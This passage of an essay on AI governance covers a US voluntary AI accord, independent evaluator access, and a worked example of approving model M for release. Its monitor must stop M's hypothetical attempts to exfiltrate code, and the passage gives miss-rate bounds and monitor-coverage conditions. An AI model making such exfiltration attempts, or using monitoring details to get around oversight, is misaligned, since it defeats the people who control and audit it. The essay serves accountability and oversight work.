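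The fourth promise could help a director in Toner's position, because bad news would no longer have to pass through the chief executive. But reports are not original records, and the signatories didn't promise to name a person who answers for each decision. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim compliance after very different audits.

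Trump has called the accord "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that his task force on the subject held its first official meeting in October. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what they would do about such a failure. A signatory that falsely claimed to comply could still be held liable under ordinary laws against deception.

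On 3 December the signatories agreed on a timetable with the task force, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

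Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about what they have done. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited the accord when it announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

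ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements with embedded assessors as support for its accord commitments. thezvi finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. The accord is vague enough that a company could satisfy it while breaking a more demanding promise of its own.

Voluntary commitments have produced uneven results before. Researchers scored 16 companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The highest score was 83% and the lowest was 13%.

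### One release, from claim to expiry date

Suppose M's developer has repaired the monitor and wants to sell M to 500 business customers, who would use it on their own code. Shah, the head of monitoring, drafts a claim that the monitor will stop at least 99.9% of M's attempts to send code to an unauthorised address. Her team staged 3,000 attempts, and the monitor stopped them all. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the miss rate.

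Lund, a reviewer who reports to the board, reads the original results and finds that the 3,000 attempts used only 600 distinct methods. If repeating a method adds no information, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. Shah lowers the claim to 99.5%.

Ortiz, the executive who decides, then asks how often M makes an attempt. In internal use it made 12 attempts in 120,000 sessions, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 customers with a million sessions a month would produce about 100 attempts a month and up to 0.5 misses, or up to three misses in six months. Ortiz considers this too many. She approves 100 customers with 200,000 sessions a month, which lowers the figure to at most 0.6 misses in six months.

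| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | May the company sell M to 500 business customers? |
| Versions | M as saved on 20 May; monitor version 3 |
| Claim and owner | The monitor stops at least 99.5% of attempts to send out code; Shah |
| Evidence | All 3,000 trials, the earlier batch with four misses, the fixes made since, and the logs of internal use |
| Assumptions | The monitor runs in every session; M behaves in customers' systems as it does in the company's |
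| Review | Lund; lowered the claim from 99.9% |
| Dissent | Weiss, an evaluator: some customers use network tools that nobody has tested |
| Rules in force | Safety framework of 1 June, copy attached |
| Decision | Approved on 12 June for 100 customers, none of them using the untested tools |
| Approver | Ortiz, who could have refused; she read the safety case and the dissent, and relied on Lund for the statistics |
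| Conditions | The head of engineering confirms every day that the monitor covers all sessions; if it doesn't, he suspends M |
| Expiry | 12 December, or sooner if M or the monitor changes or the monitor misses a real attempt |
| After expiry | No new customers; existing ones return to the previous model within 14 days unless Ortiz renews the approval |

In August the engineers finish an improved version of M. They can't install it for customers under the June approval, because the change would end that approval. Shah has to rerun the trials or explain why the old ones still apply, and Ortiz has to decide again. Without the expiry entry, the June claim could still be applied to M after several updates because nobody had withdrawn it.

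Even with the record, Ortiz's estimate could be too low, because customers' code may trigger the behavior in M more often than the company's own code did. But an investigator would know which estimate she had used, who had supplied it and who had doubted it.

### Which structure would expose which failure

The table gives a judgement of how each structure would deal with four kinds of failure, assuming that people use it properly.

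| Structure | False report of approval | Undocumented exemption | Stale claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner and approver | Yes, if someone asks the approver | Only if exemptions need a named approver too | Yes, if the owner keeps checking | No, since the owner may sincerely believe it |
| Independent reviewer | Only if the reviewer sees the report | No, since the model never reaches review | Only at a fresh review | Yes |
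| Board access to originals | Yes | Only with a full list of launches | Perhaps, from the dates | Rarely, without expert help |
| Internal audit | Yes | Yes, by comparing launches with approvals | Yes | Partly; it can show that evidence is missing |
| External audit | If within its scope | If within its scope | If within its scope | Yes |
| Personal certification | Deters it, but doesn't expose it | Deters it, if the certificate covers exemptions | Yes, if signers must check and renew it | Only if the signer looks at the evidence |
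| Personal Understanding Statement | No | No | Perhaps, if the signer asks what has changed | Perhaps, if someone tests the signer |
| Decision record with an expiry date | Yes | Yes, if nothing can launch without one | Yes | Partly; it shows what the approver relied on |

No single structure reliably covers every case. The reviewer is strongest on unsupported claims but can't help when a model skips review. For the disputed exemption of GPT-4 Turbo, the most useful structure would have been a rule that an exemption counts only if the responsible lawyer has signed it. Mira Murati could then have checked for Jason Kwon's signature instead of comparing two men's accounts.

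### Delay, paperwork and signers without power

These structures take time, and delay can be dangerous if it holds up a repair. A company can reserve the full process for decisions that give a model new abilities, users or access. It can also let any engineer turn off a model or turn on a monitor without asking permission. Routine updates could go ahead under a standing approval with written limits. Employees would then be tempted to describe big changes as routine, which is one more reason for auditors to check a sample of the exemptions.

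People who expect blame also write to protect themselves. They add caveats to everything, and an executive learns very little from 40 pages of equally weighted warnings. The Nimrod safety case took years to write and still missed the hazard. Page limits may help a little, but checking claims against later events would probably help more. In December, someone could compare Shah's 99.5% and Ortiz's estimate of M's attempts with what happened, and the company could reward the people whose claims proved accurate.

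Named signers may have no real power to refuse, for example because they would lose their jobs over it. An auditor can't learn this from titles or organisation charts, but can ask how often the signer has refused or narrowed a request and what happened next. A year without refusals doesn't prove that the signer approves requests automatically, since teams may drop weak proposals before she sees them. It would be more worrying if managers had overruled her, passed her over for promotion or found another signer after she said no.
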